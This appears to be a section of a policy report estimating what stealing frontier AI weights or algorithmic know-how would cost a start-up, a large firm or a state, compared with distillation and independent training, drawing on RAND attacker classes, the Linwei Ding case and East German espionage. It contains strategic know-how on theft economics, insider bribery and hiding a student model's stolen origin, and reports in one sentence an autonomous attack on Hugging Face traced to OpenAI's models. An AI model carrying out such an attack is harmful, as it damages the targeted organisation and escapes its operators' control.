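RAND defines five classes of attacker, called operational capacities, and five matching security levels. A later RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), reprints the definitions unchanged.

| Class | Typical attacker | People and time | Budget | What the attacker already has | Matching security level |
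|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur | One person, several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing | SL1 likely stops these attacks |
| OC2 | Professional hacker looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal tools | SL2 likely stops most |
| OC3 | Crime syndicate, industrial spies or an insider | Ten people, several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, or an insider's access | SL3 likely stops these attacks |
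| OC4 | Leading state agency, standard operation | 100 people, one year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state powers | SL4 likely stops most |
| OC5 | Top state agency, highest priority | 1,000 people, several years | Up to $1 billion | Infrastructure and access built over decades | SL5 could plausibly claim to stop most |

If a lab has reached SL2, the weakest attacker likely to succeed is in OC3, and the theft would cost up to $1 million. At SL3 it would cost up to $10 million, and at SL4 up to $1 billion. Outsiders can rarely check which level a lab has reached, so stealing the same weights could plausibly cost $1 million or $1 billion.

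The budgets are round numbers with large gaps between them. An operation costing $50 million falls into OC5 even though it is much closer to the OC4 limit. RAND describes the classes as thresholds along a continuum, so an analyst can reasonably use a figure in between.

It is also unclear how far the budgets cover wages. An OC4 operation employs 100 people for a year on at most $10 million, which leaves $100,000 for each person and nothing for equipment. At $200,000 each, wages alone would come to $20 million. At the same rate, the 3,000 person-years of a three-year OC5 operation would cost $600 million, which fits within its budget. For OC4, it makes more sense to treat the $10 million as spending on top of the wages of people the state already employs, which brings the full cost to about $30 million.

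### Where the figures come from

RAND interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in information security. The others were six government security specialists, six people from the security industry, four independent AI experts with experience at frontier companies, and two insider-threat specialists. RAND consulted them when drawing up the attacker classes. It did not derive the budgets from the accounts of past operations.

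The experts also scored, from 1 to 5, how feasible each of 38 kinds of attack was for each class. Most commented on only a minority of the 38, and RAND describes each result as a "center of mass" of opinion, not a mathematical average. The experts agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about the two state classes, which matter most for frontier weights.

These scores cannot be converted into the probability of stealing a model. Each score covers a single step, which counts as a success if it brings the thief closer to the weights. The scores are also for an average technology company with only basic security. A real theft requires several steps to succeed in a row against a better-defended target. If it took four steps, each with a 70% chance of success, the theft would succeed 24% of the time.

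RAND assumes that a foreign state is trying to steal the weights in secret. If a developer's own government were willing to use police or legal powers against it, the weights would be much harder to protect and would cost less to steal than the estimates in the table.

### What a state has already paid for

The budgets leave out the infrastructure that an attacker had before the operation began. Building it could be the largest cost for a company starting from nothing, but a state with a large intelligence service has already paid for it, so the relevant figure for the state is the extra cost of one more operation.

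Suppose an agency has spent $50 million on tools that it expects to use in 20 operations, or $2.5 million per operation. A 21st operation would add almost nothing to the cost of the tools if they survived it. But if the victim discovers them and software makers fix the flaws they rely on, the agency can no longer use them elsewhere. The estimated cost of an operation should therefore include the chance of losing the tools multiplied by the cost of replacing them. At a 20% chance, that adds $10 million, which equals the entire OC4 budget.

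The extra cost seems small compared with the scale of state cyber programmes. RAND notes that the US Defense Department allocated at least $3.7 billion to cyber operations in 2020, and that North Korea allegedly spends $400 million to $800 million a year. Former FBI director Christopher Wray implied that China has more than 175,000 hackers. If so, an OC4 operation would occupy about 0.06% of them and an OC5 operation about 0.6%.

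The leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, according to RAND. A hundred operations at the full budget would cost $1 billion a year and employ 10,000 people, which is consistent with these totals. A state that wants a model's weights therefore mostly has to give up other work its agency could have done with the same people. But North Korea's whole annual cyber budget would not cover an OC5 operation at the upper limit, although the country could spread the cost over several years.

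### Failed attempts and exposure

RAND's budgets are for one operation, whether or not it works. If every attempt costs the same and has the same chance of success, the average cost of a successful theft is:

expected outlay per theft = outlay per attempt ÷ chance of success

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | OC4 at $10 million | OC5 at $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $20 million | $2 billion |
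| 20% | $50 million | $5 billion |
| 5% | $200 million | $20 billion |

These figures are only illustrations, because no public source gives the true chance of success. At a 20% chance, the expected outlay is about the same as the lower estimates for training an equivalent model independently, so the OC5 limit alone is a poor measure of what a well-protected model costs to steal.

A state can also make many cheap attempts. If each had a 5% chance of success, ten OC4 operations would cost $100 million and have a 40% chance of succeeding at least once. But attempts on the same lab are not independent. The true chance could be higher if a failed attempt teaches the attackers something, or lower if it alerts the lab and makes later attempts harder.

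The estimate should include the expected penalty for being caught as a separate item. If a state has a 10% chance of being caught, and being caught would cost it $500 million in sanctions and lost trade, the expected penalty is $50 million, five times the OC4 budget. A state already under heavy sanctions has less to lose. An operation can incur the penalty even if it fails to obtain the weights.

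If a new frontier model appears every six months, a thief that wants to keep up needs two successful thefts a year. At a 20% chance of success, that would take ten OC4 operations on average and cost $100 million a year. Lasting access to the lab would reduce the cost, but it would also give the lab more time to detect the intruder.

### The main items in the budget

Staff are probably the largest cost for an attacker that has to hire everyone. The OC4 definition includes specialists in human sources and physical operations as well as hackers. A company that hired such a team would have to trust a hundred people to keep a serious crime secret. States can offer legal protection and a career, which a company cannot easily match however much it pays.

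Software vulnerabilities, the flaws that let an outsider into a system, are easier to price because people buy and sell them. But an operation may need several, and a flaw can suddenly become worthless if the software's maker fixes it. RAND's figure of $500,000 for a browser flaw illustrates how analysts make these estimates and should not be read as a current price.

Recruiting an insider can replace much of this work. RAND's experts increasingly agreed that insiders were a significant risk, and RAND puts them in OC3 because defending against them takes about as much investment as defending against a crime syndicate. For a junior researcher on $350,000 a year, a bribe worth ten years' pay would be $3.5 million, more than the OC3 budget but well within OC4's, though someone acting from loyalty, resentment or fear might not ask for any money.

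The size of the weights file helps the defender. An engineer can remember a model's design but not several terabytes of numbers, and RAND expects copying to become easier to detect or prevent as frontier models grow. For the thief, copying the file mostly means spending time and taking risks. Many employees and programs need to use the weights, but few need to read the whole file, so a lab can restrict copying without stopping most work.

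### Running a stolen model

According to RAND, a thief who has the weights needs only chips and the model's architecture, the plan of how its parts connect, which the thief might be able to infer from the weights. In 2024, RAND estimated the computing cost of running a leading model at under $5 per million tokens. A newer, larger model would require a new estimate.

Suppose the stolen model has 3 trillion weights, stored in one byte each, and uses 150 billion of them for every token. The weights take up 3 terabytes, and an H800 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so storing them alone takes 38 chips. Servers usually hold eight chips, and the model needs spare memory for the text it is working on, so 48 chips in six servers is a reasonable minimum. Renting them at $2 per chip-hour would cost $96 an hour, or $840,000 a year. Buying them at $30,000 each would cost $1.4 million before servers and networking.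 A thief might prefer to buy, since renting means putting the stolen weights on somebody else's machines.

Producing a token takes about two operations per active weight, or 3 × 10^11 in this case. The number of tokens that one copy of the model can produce is then:

tokens per second = chips × peak chip speed × utilisation ÷ operations per token

At 5% utilisation, 48 H800s would produce about 7,900 tokens a second, or 680 million a day. The cost would be $3.40 per million tokens, close to RAND's earlier estimate and far below the $25 Anthropic charges for output. The cost would fall to $1.70 at 10% utilisation and rise to $17 at 1%.

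| Use of the stolen model | Tokens per day | Copies | H800s | Chip rental per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One copy, used around the clock | 680 million | 1 | 48 | $0.84 million |
| 1,000 officials, 500,000 tokens each in an eight-hour day | 500 million | 3 | 144 | $2.5 million |
| 10 million customers, 20,000 tokens each, spread evenly | 200 billion | 293 | 14,064 | $246 million |

A state that wanted the model only for a government department would spend less on chips in a year than on a single OC4 operation. A company that wanted to serve the public would spend many times the cost of the theft on chips, and more if its customers all used the service at the same time of day.

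Staff could cost as much as the chips in the small cases. The thief has to write or adapt software to run an unfamiliar model on its own hardware. Ten engineers for six months would again cost about $1 million. The original developer already has code that does this, but a thief who steals only the weights doesn't get it.

### What happened when insiders took AI secrets

The prosecution of Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer convicted in January, provides rare evidence about the finances of an insider theft. Ding joined Google in 2019. Prosecutors said he uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). A later indictment put the number at more than 1,000. The files described Google's chips, the hardware that connects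 them and the software that makes thousands of them work together.

Ding needed no team, no stock of software flaws and almost no money, because his job already gave him access. RAND's $1 million budget for OC3 is therefore of little use for estimating what an insider spends. Ding also obtained far less than a working model. He had founded a company in China that planned to replicate Google's computing platform, but his lawyer told the jury that he never used, transferred or tried to sell the files, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). The trial evidence suggested that the theft was "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

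Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that in August the judge threw out Ding's seven convictions for economic espionage, finding too little evidence that Ding had intended or known that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. The jury had also convicted him on seven counts of trade secret theft. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* says he acted for China's benefit, and many accounts still describe the case as Chinese state espionage. Because of the ruling, the case is not a sound basis for estimating what a state pays.

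The punishment was also much lighter than the law allowed. The seven remaining counts each carried up to ten years in prison and a $250,000 fine, or 70 years and $1.75 million in total. The judge sentenced Ding to a year minus a day and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Using the legal maximum as the expected penalty would have overstated the prison time by a factor of 70.

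In October the US government also sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to Ding, as Hess (2026) reported in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*. Ding is appealing against his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

In the known leaks, obtaining the actual weights cost even less. RAND reported in 2024 that a leading model's weights had leaked irretrievably at least once, and perhaps twice. It cites Meta's LLaMA, which appeared online in 2023, and a model by the French company Mistral, which leaked in early 2024. Both developers had already given copies to outsiders, so nobody had to break into a guarded server. Weights cost close to nothing to obtain when a developer shares them carelessly, but these cases are no guide to the cost of stealing a closed model from a lab that protects it.

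As of December 2026, there appears to be no confirmed public case of a rival stealing a leading closed model's weights. This is only weak evidence that such thefts are difficult. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public, and most intrusions by the most advanced groups last for years before anyone discovers them. Public cases are mainly failures, so estimates based on them will understate how likely theft is to succeed and overstate how heavily it is punished.

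### East Germany's industrial espionage

Economists can measure what East Germany's spies achieved because its foreign intelligence service kept a database of everything its informants sent from abroad, and the database survived the fall of the Berlin Wall by luck. Glitz and Meyersson took records of 189,725 items received between 1970 and 1989, assigned each item to one or more industries based on its keywords, and tested whether industries that received more stolen information caught up with their West German counterparts.

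They measured total factor productivity, the output an industry gets from a given amount of labour and capital. They compared changes in the productivity gap between West and East with earlier flows of information, controlling for research spending and the size of the initial gap. When the flow rose by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation in the data, the gap in log productivity fell by 6.9 percentage points.

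The service may have sent spies to industries that were about to improve anyway. To address this, Glitz and Meyersson used only information from informants who were already active at the start of the period, and separately looked at what happened when informants suddenly stopped reporting. Both methods gave somewhat larger effects. They also checked that the stolen information did not predict changes in the gap between West Germany and other developed countries, which it should not have affected.

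The size of the total benefit is less certain. In the 2017 paper, the average productivity gap in 1989 was 189%, and would have been 6.3 percentage points larger without espionage. If a 189% gap means that the West was 2.89 times as productive, East Germany's productivity relative to the West would have been only about 2% lower without it. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020), the published version, puts the figure at 13.3%. The published estimate deserves more weight, but a result that changes this much between versions should not be the basis for a precise forecast.

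The effect was much larger in electronics, where the 2017 paper estimates the gap would have been 562% instead of 416%. Across the economy, a few high-quality items produced most of the benefit, and industries closest to the Western frontier gained most. Both results suggest that stolen AI secrets are worth most to a rival that already has a capable lab. A weights file is an extreme case of a single valuable item, although running it takes much less expertise than rebuilding an industrial process.

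The Washington think tank ITIF (2020) reports that an €11 million programme brought in €5.8 billion, a return of more than 500 to 1. The cost looks too low, because the department responsible for scientific and technical espionage had about 260 full-time staff at the end of 1988, and €11 million would be only about €42,000 for each of them. If the €11 million is an annual figure, it probably leaves out most of the cost of building and running a network of informants over decades, just as RAND's budgets leave out existing infrastructure. But even if the true cost was ten times as high, the return would still have been more than 50 to 1.

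Glitz and Meyersson found that espionage also tended to crowd out East Germany's own research, which they measured with patents. Intelligence budgets don't record this loss. The historian Kristie Macrakis had argued that the programme ultimately failed, because secrecy clashed with the openness that science needs and stealing took resources from invention. Glitz and Meyersson agree about the damage to research but still judge the programme a success. Their main estimate probably overstates the net gain, because it accounts for research activity separately. A state that relied on stolen weights could likewise end up with a good model but a weaker team to build the next one.

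### Stealing know-how instead

East Germany mostly stole knowledge of how to make things, and a rival can steal the same kind of knowledge from an AI lab. A model's weights are one file, but the methods used to build the model are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call these methods "algorithmic insights", a category close to Toner's "algorithmic secrets".

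Such insights are often compact enough to steal without moving a large file, and sometimes without entering a computer system. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts, who thought that even OC1 attackers could exploit several of the routes by which know-how leaks. Those routes succeed mainly because of human and organisational mistakes, and the experts worried most about human sources, including employees who reveal too much in conversation. In the best case for the thief, know-how therefore costs under $1,000. A complete training method that fills tens of thousands of lines of code would cost much more to steal.

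The report, published in July 2026, does not try to put a dollar value on any particular theft. The savings in independent training give a rough estimate. Better methods have roughly halved the computing needed for a given result every eight months, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat as a threefold gain a year. If stolen know-how put a rival one year further ahead, the illustrative $0.94 billion training run would cost about $0.31 billion, a saving of $0.63 billion.

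The thief could save even more by skipping experiments. At OpenAI's ratio, a developer would spend about $8.9 billion on other R&D compute alongside that run. If the stolen material made half of that compute unnecessary, the thief would save $4.4 billion. These savings are worth nothing to a rival that cannot afford the rest of the programme. Any follower would also get some of these savings anyway from published papers and new employees, and they shrink quickly if other labs discover the same method a few weeks later.

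Know-how and weights therefore suit different thieves. A government department that wants to use a model next month needs the weights and a few dozen chips. A large developer with its own data centres may gain more from the methods, because it can apply them to every later model without releasing an obvious copy of someone else's model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers. Anyone who had stolen this method before publication could have used it to improve every model they trained afterwards.

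Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a thief with access to a model's weights can learn some of the methods used to create them. An estimate that adds the full value of the methods to the full value of the weights would therefore count part of the benefit twice.

### How AI changes the price for attackers and defenders

RAND's budgets date from 2024, before AI systems could do much of a skilled hacker's work. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, detected an autonomous attack on its systems that turned out to come from OpenAI's models (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #78*). Intelligence agencies have warned that AI-powered attacks on advanced systems may be only months away.

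RAND's classes still work if AI reduces the number of people an attack needs, but its budgets may be too high. An OC4 operation is about as capable as 100 experienced people working for a year. If ten people with AI can do the same work, they belong in OC4 by that measure, even though they spend much less than RAND assumed. But OC4 also includes state powers that AI does not provide, such as legal cover and the ability to intercept communications. A crime syndicate with good AI would therefore fall between OC3 and OC4.

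How much AI reduces the cost of a theft depends on how much of the work it can do. Making software flaws easier to find does not cut the cost of recruiting an insider or getting into a building by as much. Suppose a $10 million operation spends 60% of its budget on tasks that AI makes ten times cheaper. Those tasks now cost $0.6 million and the rest still cost $4 million, for a total of $4.6 million. Even if AI made those tasks free, the operation would cost $4 million.

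Defenders can use the same tools, and they have the advantage of full access to their own code. Suppose a lab's systems contain 100 serious flaws, the attacker and the lab search independently, and each finds the same share p of them. If the lab fixes everything it finds before the attacker can use it, the number of flaws left for the attacker is:

usable flaws = 100 × p × (1 − p)

If a system has 100 flaws and each side independently finds 10% of them, the attacker finds on average 9 that the defender missed. That number rises to 25 when each side finds 50%, then falls to 9 at 90% and about 1 at 99%, though the attacker may need only one. Better tools on both sides therefore help the attacker at first and the defender later, and the risk is greatest in the middle, when AI finds many flaws but still misses many.

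In practice, the contest is less even than this. If both sides use similar tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps a lab that searches first. But a lab also runs software made by other companies and has to wait for them to fix it, and an attacker can exploit a flaw in the meantime.

AI could also make high security cheaper. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that protecting know-how at the fourth level means reducing the exposed parts of a system until staff can check everything that remains, often by hand. Much of that work is reviewing code, which AI can increasingly do. But a lab's own AI tools can also leak secrets. A coding assistant with access to all of a company's code may reveal a method to an employee who isn't allowed to see it.

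An analyst estimating the cost of a theft in late 2026 should therefore adjust for AI separately in each part of the operation. RAND's 2024 figures for finding flaws and writing software are probably too high if the lab is slow to make repairs, but could be too low if it searches its systems thoroughly for flaws and fixes them fast. The figures for insiders, physical access and the chips to run the model need much less adjustment.

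## Comparing the routes for a start-up, a large firm and a state

The estimates in the last four sections measure different things. The training figures cover a whole programme, the query bill covers only one input to a programme, and RAND's theft budgets cover a single attempt that may fail. The table lists the estimates side by side and shows what kind of evidence supports each one.

| Route | Outlay | Time | Chance of success (assumed) | What the rival obtains | What it must already have | Evidence for the outlay |
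|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train a frontier model | $5.5–17 billion | 1–2 years | 30–80% | Its own model and the know-how for the next | Experienced engineers, access to 95,000 or more B200s | Accounts |
| Train as a close follower | $370–610 million a year | 1–2 years | 50–90% | Its own model, some months behind | Engineers, thousands of chips | Accounts |
| Distil one skill | $2.4–4.2 million | About 6 months | 40–80% | A specialist model | An open base model | Published training records, list prices |
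| Distil broadly | $124–305 million | 6–12 months | 50–90% | A general model weaker than its teacher | A base model, practice tasks for reinforcement learning | Disclosed traffic for the queries, accounts for most of the rest |
| Steal from a lab at SL2 | Up to $1 million | Several months | 5–50% | An exact copy | Hacking tools or an insider, chips | Expert judgement |
| Steal from a lab at SL3 | Up to $10 million, or $30 million with wages | About a year | 5–50% | An exact copy | An intelligence service, chips | Expert judgement |
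| Steal from a lab at SL4 | Up to $1 billion | Several years | 5–50% | An exact copy | One of the best intelligence services, chips | Expert judgement |

"Accounts" means stock-exchange filings and press reports of company finances, and "disclosed traffic" means the exchanges that Anthropic says it counted. No public source gives the chances of success. The times for theft come from RAND's attacker classes, and the other times are rough estimates of how long it takes to book chips, hire staff and train the model.

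Training costs vary about threefold. The query bill can vary far more, but it is so small that the error hardly affects the total cost of distillation. The theft budgets are the least reliable figures because they rest on expert judgement alone, and they also vary the most, by a thousandfold.

Analysts often overlook the hardware a rival must already have. DeepSeek's final training run for V3 cost $5.6 million, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an outside estimate that the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. A rival short of chips may be unable to train a frontier model at any price, but 144 H800s could run a stolen one for a thousand officials.

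### Net value for each buyer

A route is worth taking if what the rival expects to gain exceeds what it expects to lose:

net value = chance of success × value of what it obtains at that date − outlay − expected penalty

"Value" here means value beyond what the rival could get from the best open-weight model. Just using that free model therefore has a net value of zero, and a route with a negative net value is worse.

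The next table applies the formula to invented but plausible inputs. Most of the outlays come from the middle of the ranges above. The values, chances and penalties are illustrative, and an analyst should replace them.

| Buyer and route ($ million) | Chance | Value | Outlay | Expected penalty | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up: train as a close follower for a year | 20% | 100 | 490 | 0 | −470 |
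| Start-up: distil one skill | 60% | 10 | 3.3 | 0.3 | +2.4 |
| Start-up: steal weights | 5% | 10 | 1 | 6 | −6.5 |
| Large firm: improve its model by its own work | 80% | 200 | 150 | 0 | +10 |
| Large firm: improve its model by distilling | 80% | 200 | 50 | 50 | +60 |
| Large firm: steal weights | 10% | 300 | 30 | 400 | −400 |
| State: train a frontier model | 60% | 500 | 11,000 | 0 | −10,700 |
| State: distil broadly | 70% | 150 | 215 | 10 | −120 |
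| State: steal weights | 20% | 500 | 10 | 50 | +40 |

The large firm already has a model, so its figures are the extra cost and extra value of improving it. Distillation costs the firm $50 million, with $20 million going to queries and $30 million to filtering and training. A stolen copy is worth only $300 million to the firm because it could not sell access openly. The state wants a private copy for its own officials, and the lab it targets has reached SL3. The state's figures leave out about $3.5 million for chips and engineers in the first year, which is too little to change the result.

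### Where the ranking flips

With these inputs, the start-up and the large firm do best by distilling, and the state does best by stealing. Changing one input at a time shows how much each result depends on that input.

The start-up should distil unless its chance of success falls below 36% or the product is worth less than $6 million, in which case it would do better to use the free model as it is. Theft would be better than distillation only if its chance of success rose from 5% to 94%. Even without the penalty, the start-up would lose $0.5 million on average by stealing.

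The start-up's closest alternative is to distil from an open model instead of a closed one, which breaks no competitor's terms if the model's licence allows it. Suppose this costs $3.2 million, carries no penalty and yields a product worth $8 million. The net value is $1.6 million, compared with $2.4 million for distilling from the closed model. The open model becomes the better choice once its product is worth 93% as much as the closed model's. Open models are a few months behind the frontier, so this may already be true for many start-ups.

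For the large firm, the choice between distilling and doing the work itself depends mostly on the penalty. The table's $50 million is the expected penalty from a 5% chance of losing $1 billion. If that chance rises above 10%, doing the work itself becomes the better choice. The same is true if distillation's chance of success drops below 55%, or if the cost of independent work falls from $150 million to under $100 million. The firm would steal only if the copy were worth about $4.9 billion to it, or if several inputs changed at once.

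The state's result is easier to overturn. Theft stops being worthwhile if the chance of success falls below 12%, the copy is worth less than $300 million, or the expected penalty exceeds $90 million. The outlay could rise fivefold to $50 million before the net value reached zero, so the result is less sensitive to the cost of the operation than to its chance of success, the copy's value and the expected penalty. But at a lab with SL4 protection, an operation could cost $1 billion, and at the same 20% chance of success the copy would have to be worth more than $5 billion.

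A state that wants its own AI industry should also value independent training much more highly. In this example, training a frontier model becomes a better choice than theft once success is worth more than about $18 billion. Large countries might well value it that highly, because they would also gain trained engineers, know-how for later models and freedom from foreign suppliers. The state's ranking of the routes therefore depends mainly on whether it wants to use a good model or be able to build one.

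Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a thief without the resources to use stolen methods could sell them or pass them on. A state might therefore steal methods its own agencies can't use and give them to a domestic company.

### How fast a stolen copy loses value

The state's $500 million assumes that the copy gives it five months of advantage over free models, worth $100 million a month. More generally:

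value of a copy = monthly value × (months until an open model matches it − months from its release until the copy is working)

The gap in the table is six months, and the state has its stolen copy running one month after the model's release. The time the theft takes does not count as delay, because an intruder who needs a year to get in can take whichever model is newest by then. Delay is harder to avoid in distillation, because the distiller has to collect answers and train a student after the teacher comes out. In the table, the state's distilled model therefore has an advantage of only a month and a half.

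The best-documented gaps are in cyber skills, probably the skills many intelligence services want most. The UK AI Security Institute tested open and closed models on 70 short tasks and on simulated attacks against whole networks. The institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the gap between them at 4 months on the short tasks and nearly 7 on the simulated attacks, down from between 6 and 10 months for most of 2025. The institute considers the second figure weaker because it rests on fewer tests. It also thinks its set-up slightly underestimates open models, which would make the true gap smaller.

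AISI warned that its result did not predict how soon open models would match the large jumps made in April by Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, have since reported for Anthropic that Z.AI's open model GLM-5.3 can build complete working exploits on its own, five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview as the first model that could. But GLM-5.3 still trailed slightly in Epoch AI's comparison. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give it a cyber score of 160, compared with 162 for GPT-5.5 and 165 for Mythos Preview. From these scores, Barry derives a gap of 6-7 months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. This estimate is newer than AISI's and fits the upper part of AISI's range, although some of the scores rest on only a few tests.

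Open models are closer in general ability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares them on an index that combines many tests. On December 3, the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched the score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. *The State of Open Source AI* (Mozilla, 2026) measures the length of tasks that models can complete and finds a gap of about 4.4 months.

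These estimates mostly measure how long ago the frontier was where open models are now. A thief needs to know how long open models will take to reach today's frontier. The two figures can differ widely. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind the American frontier when it was released in July. But its projection of Moonshot's and Z.AI's progress suggests that they would not match Mythos Preview until late December, 8.6 to 8.8 months after that model was announced. The trend for all Chinese models puts the date in March 2027, 11 months after the announcement.

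The next table applies these gaps to the state's theft, keeping the one-month delay and every other input the same.

| Estimate of the gap | Gap in months | Advantage left | Net value of theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, general ability, when Kimi K3.1 Pro came out | 2.1 | 1.1 months | −$38 million |
| Raschka, general ability, on December 3 | 3.1 | 2.1 months | −$18 million |
| AISI, short cyber tasks | 4 | 3 months | $0 |
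| Mozilla, task length | 4.4 | 3.4 months | +$8 million |
| Barry, cyber skills | 6–7 | 5–6 months | +$40–60 million |
| scaling01, forecast for Mythos Preview | 8.6 | 7.6 months | +$92 million |

Some of the published estimates are shorter than the break-even gap of four months, and others are longer. An analyst could reasonably conclude that theft is worthwhile for a state seeking cyber skills but not for one seeking a general assistant.

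The shortest gap in the table probably exaggerates how quickly a copy loses its value. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out on November 4, and it matched the score Fable 5.1 had set 64 days earlier. The same release also matched weaker closed models that no open model had caught before, and those had kept their lead for longer. Better closed models are still ahead. The 64 days is therefore the shortest lead that the release ended, and a stolen model would usually stay ahead for longer.

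scaling01's forecast, on the other hand, may be too slow. The blogger estimates that Mythos Preview was about as capable overall as Fable 5, the predecessor of Fable 5.1. If so, Kimi K3.1 Pro had overtaken it in general ability by November 4, after about seven months. The comparison mixes two indexes, so it gives only a rough date.

Analysts also disagree about whether the gap will close, and their forecasts depend heavily on which tests they use. Mozilla finds that closed models can currently handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open models can, but that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months, and a stolen closed model would then give no advantage over a free open one. scaling01 finds no sign of the gap closing on Epoch AI's general index, which gives more weight to difficult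 tests. On an index that favours everyday programming and agent work, the same method predicts that Chinese models will overtake American ones in late 2027.

In AISI's tests, a task that both models solved reliably cost $15.17 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and $6.12 with Z.AI's open GLM-5.2. A state that needs a lot of routine work might therefore prefer the open model for its lower price, even while a stolen model is still better.

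A state that wants to stay level with the leader has even less time, because the leader keeps improving. Raschka's dates imply that Fable 5.1 overtook Fable 5 after 84 days. By early December, Fable 5.2 scored 368 and the best open model scored 337. A copy of Fable 5.1 would have lost both its parity with the leader and its lead over open models within about three months, at least on this index.

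An intruder can steal a model before its release, whereas a distiller can only query a model that somebody offers. According to scaling01, Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview from February 24, six weeks before the company announced it. Six more weeks would add about $140 million to the value of the state's copy and, at a 20% chance of success, $28 million to the net value of the theft. Epoch AI points out that leading developers could keep their most powerful models to themselves or offer them only to selected customers, which would make distillation less useful. But that policy would make a stolen copy worth more, since neither distillers nor ordinary customers could get anything similar.

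### When one route makes another more useful

A rival can combine the routes, although the formula treats them as alternatives. A large developer can distil with little reduction in its own research, because queries take up so little of its budget. A developer that kept up DeepSeek's July pace for a year would send about 315 million exchanges. At the earlier estimate of 6.8 cents for a coding exchange with cached input, that would cost $21 million, or 4% to 6% of what MiniMax or Z.AI spends in a year on everything except serving customers.

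The rest of the budget still has to pay for the base model, reinforcement learning and experiments. Distilled answers are worth more to a developer that spends heavily on these. If better training data makes every chip-hour 10% more productive, it is worth $50 million to a developer with a $500 million computing budget and $0.5 million to one with $5 million. Distillation is therefore a complement to independent training for a large firm, but mainly a substitute for a start-up that would otherwise pay people to write examples.

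CNAS argues that distillation also saves scarce chips, because an American provider's computers generate the data. The saving is small. A Chinese developer that already had a model as good as the one it was querying would need about 677,000 chip-hours to generate 400 billion tokens on its own H800s, on the assumptions used earlier for a stolen model. That is 0.14% of the 468 million chip-hours needed for the illustrative frontier run. A developer that distils gains far more from the quality of the answers than from the chip time it saves.

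The blog Interconnected suggests that distillation might hold a developer back, since a student model cannot become more capable than its teacher, and that an American government that wanted to keep China behind might therefore do well to permit some of it. The blog then partly withdraws this argument because human researchers can build on what they have copied. That qualification is better supported, since reinforcement learning can take a model past its teacher. However, a developer that stopped paying for its own research would still be in trouble if it lost access to the teacher.

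A large firm could also distil from stolen weights by running them as a private teacher. It would see the teacher's full output probabilities, and no provider could close its accounts. On the earlier assumptions, 20 copies on 960 H800s would generate 400 billion tokens in about a month for $1.4 million. The firm would then sell the student, which could make the theft worth much more to it than the $300 million in the example, particularly if outsiders could not tell that the student was trained on a stolen model's outputs.

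A state can pursue every route at once, partly through other organisations. According to CNAS, Chinese developers and the Communist Party are trying to overcome American export controls through industrial espionage, distillation and obtaining more computing power, which they do by smuggling chips, renting foreign hardware and making their own. The state can benefit from distillation without paying for it. CNAS reports that a Chinese military unit responsible for psychological warfare against Taiwan has worked with a company on a system that runs on DeepSeek's models.

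In the example, distilling broadly cost the state $120 million more than it gained. If domestic companies pay the $215 million instead, the state gains $95 million net, more than the $40 million it expects from theft. Doing both has a net value of $114 million, which is more than either route alone but less than their $135 million sum, because a stolen copy adds less when the state already has a good distilled model. A state in this position should tolerate distillation and also attempt theft, unless one makes the other more likely to fail.

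A large distillation campaign alerts the developer that a rival is interested in its model, and the developer may then protect its weights better. The figures above leave out this effect, which nobody has measured.

### What rivals' behaviour reveals

If these calculations are roughly right, we would expect large developers to distil often, adjust quickly to new models and continue after the first accusations. The campaigns Anthropic describes fit that prediction, but low prices alone would also explain them.

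*Distilling The Moat* (DSHR's Blog, 2026) argues that distillation works because AI companies sell their services at a loss, and that they could make it uneconomic only by charging prices that would drive away paying customers. The second point is convincing, but even much higher prices might not stop distillation. In the large-firm example, query prices would have to rise 3.5-fold before independent work became the better choice. The start-up, which spends only about $0.1 million on queries, would still break even if prices rose 25-fold.

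The same post suggests that developers need fewer exchanges as they approach the frontier, and contrasts MiniMax's 13 million with DeepSeek's 150,000. Anthropic later counted 12.1 million exchanges from DeepSeek in two weeks, which undermines that comparison. A developer close to the frontier may need less help overall, but probably with longer and harder tasks, each of which uses more tokens.

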